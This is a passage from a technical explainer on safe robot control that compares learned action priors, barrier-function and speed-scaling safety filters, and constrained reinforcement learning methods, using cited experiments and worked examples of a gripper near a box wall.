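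A prior trained on contact labels is weakest here, because those labels do not mark a fast approach as unsafe. Reachability fits this case best, because engineers can measure speeds and braking distances. PACS runs its checks 1,000 times per second, so an arm at 1 m/s moves only a millimetre between them. PACS can also allow gentle contact if the arm's kinetic energy stays below the threshold for pain or injury.

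A constrained method can learn to brake in time, though not reliably. Hao, Liu and Xu tested trained policies in a simulation where a vehicle had to stop before an obstacle, starting from 15 combinations of distance and speed. PPO-Lagrangian and two related methods each failed to stop in time from at least one combination. CPO and CCPO always stopped, but CPO's average driving cost was 39% above the optimum, compared with 1% for CCPO. CCPO's learned risk estimate distinguishes states that are safe now from states in which the vehicle can still stop, which an average cost does not.

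### Adding a filter to a prior

A prior and a filter can work in sequence. The task policy picks an abstract action, the decoder turns it into a motor command, and the filter checks the command before the arm moves.

Suppose the gripper is 0.5 cm from the right wall of a narrow box, but SAFER's encoder infers a wide one. With z = 0.8, which is within a limit of 1.5, the decoder moves the gripper right at 1.6 cm/s. The barrier function from the earlier example cuts the speed to 1 cm/s and keeps lowering it, so the gripper stops short of the wall. The filter works in this example because it uses the measured distance to the wall, not the inferred context.

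With the filter in place, engineers can also loosen the limit on z, which would then only have to keep z in the range covered by the decoder's training examples. In the invented counts used to explain that limit, raising it from 1.5 back to 3 would recover 350 safe commands.

A poorly chosen safety filter can make a policy fail at its task. Römer and colleagues tested diffusion policies on three simulated tasks with an object moving around the table. With a barrier-function filter that pushed the arm off its planned path, average success was only 4%, because the arm ended up in positions that no demonstration covered. With PACS, which only slows the arm along the path, success was 69% when the arm had to stop before any contact and 72% when gentle contact was allowed. The policy succeeded 91% of the time without a filter, but it used a different controller, so the filter may not account for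 the whole difference. They also left velocity out of the policy's inputs so that slowing the arm would not give the policy unfamiliar inputs.

Braking is not always enough, for example when an object is already tipping over. Nakamura and colleagues draw candidate actions from both the diffusion policy and the safety policy, and execute the safe one closest to what the diffusion policy proposed. From one starting position, however, the robot stalled in 60% of trials, partly because the corrections sometimes led the policy into unfamiliar situations. SAFER could similarly sample many values of z, decode them and discard the commands that fail the check, so that every command the robot executes would still come from the prior.

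If the task policy keeps learning with the filter in place, it faces the same aliasing as with projection, and the same remedies apply. The program should store the proposed z, as Recovery RL does with proposed actions, and subtract from the reward a penalty that grows with the correction. The policy can then learn to propose commands that pass the check unchanged.

Nobody has measured the boxes in the box tasks, so engineers can't use a barrier function on distance and would have to train an image-based filter on the recorded contacts. If the prior proposed a contact at 3% of steps and the filter missed 5% of those, contacts would fall to 0.15% of steps. But the filter would use the same camera as SAFER's encoder, so both would tend to make errors when the gripper hides the wall, and the true rate could be much closer to 3%. A contact or distance sensor on the gripper would give the filter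 information that the prior lacks.
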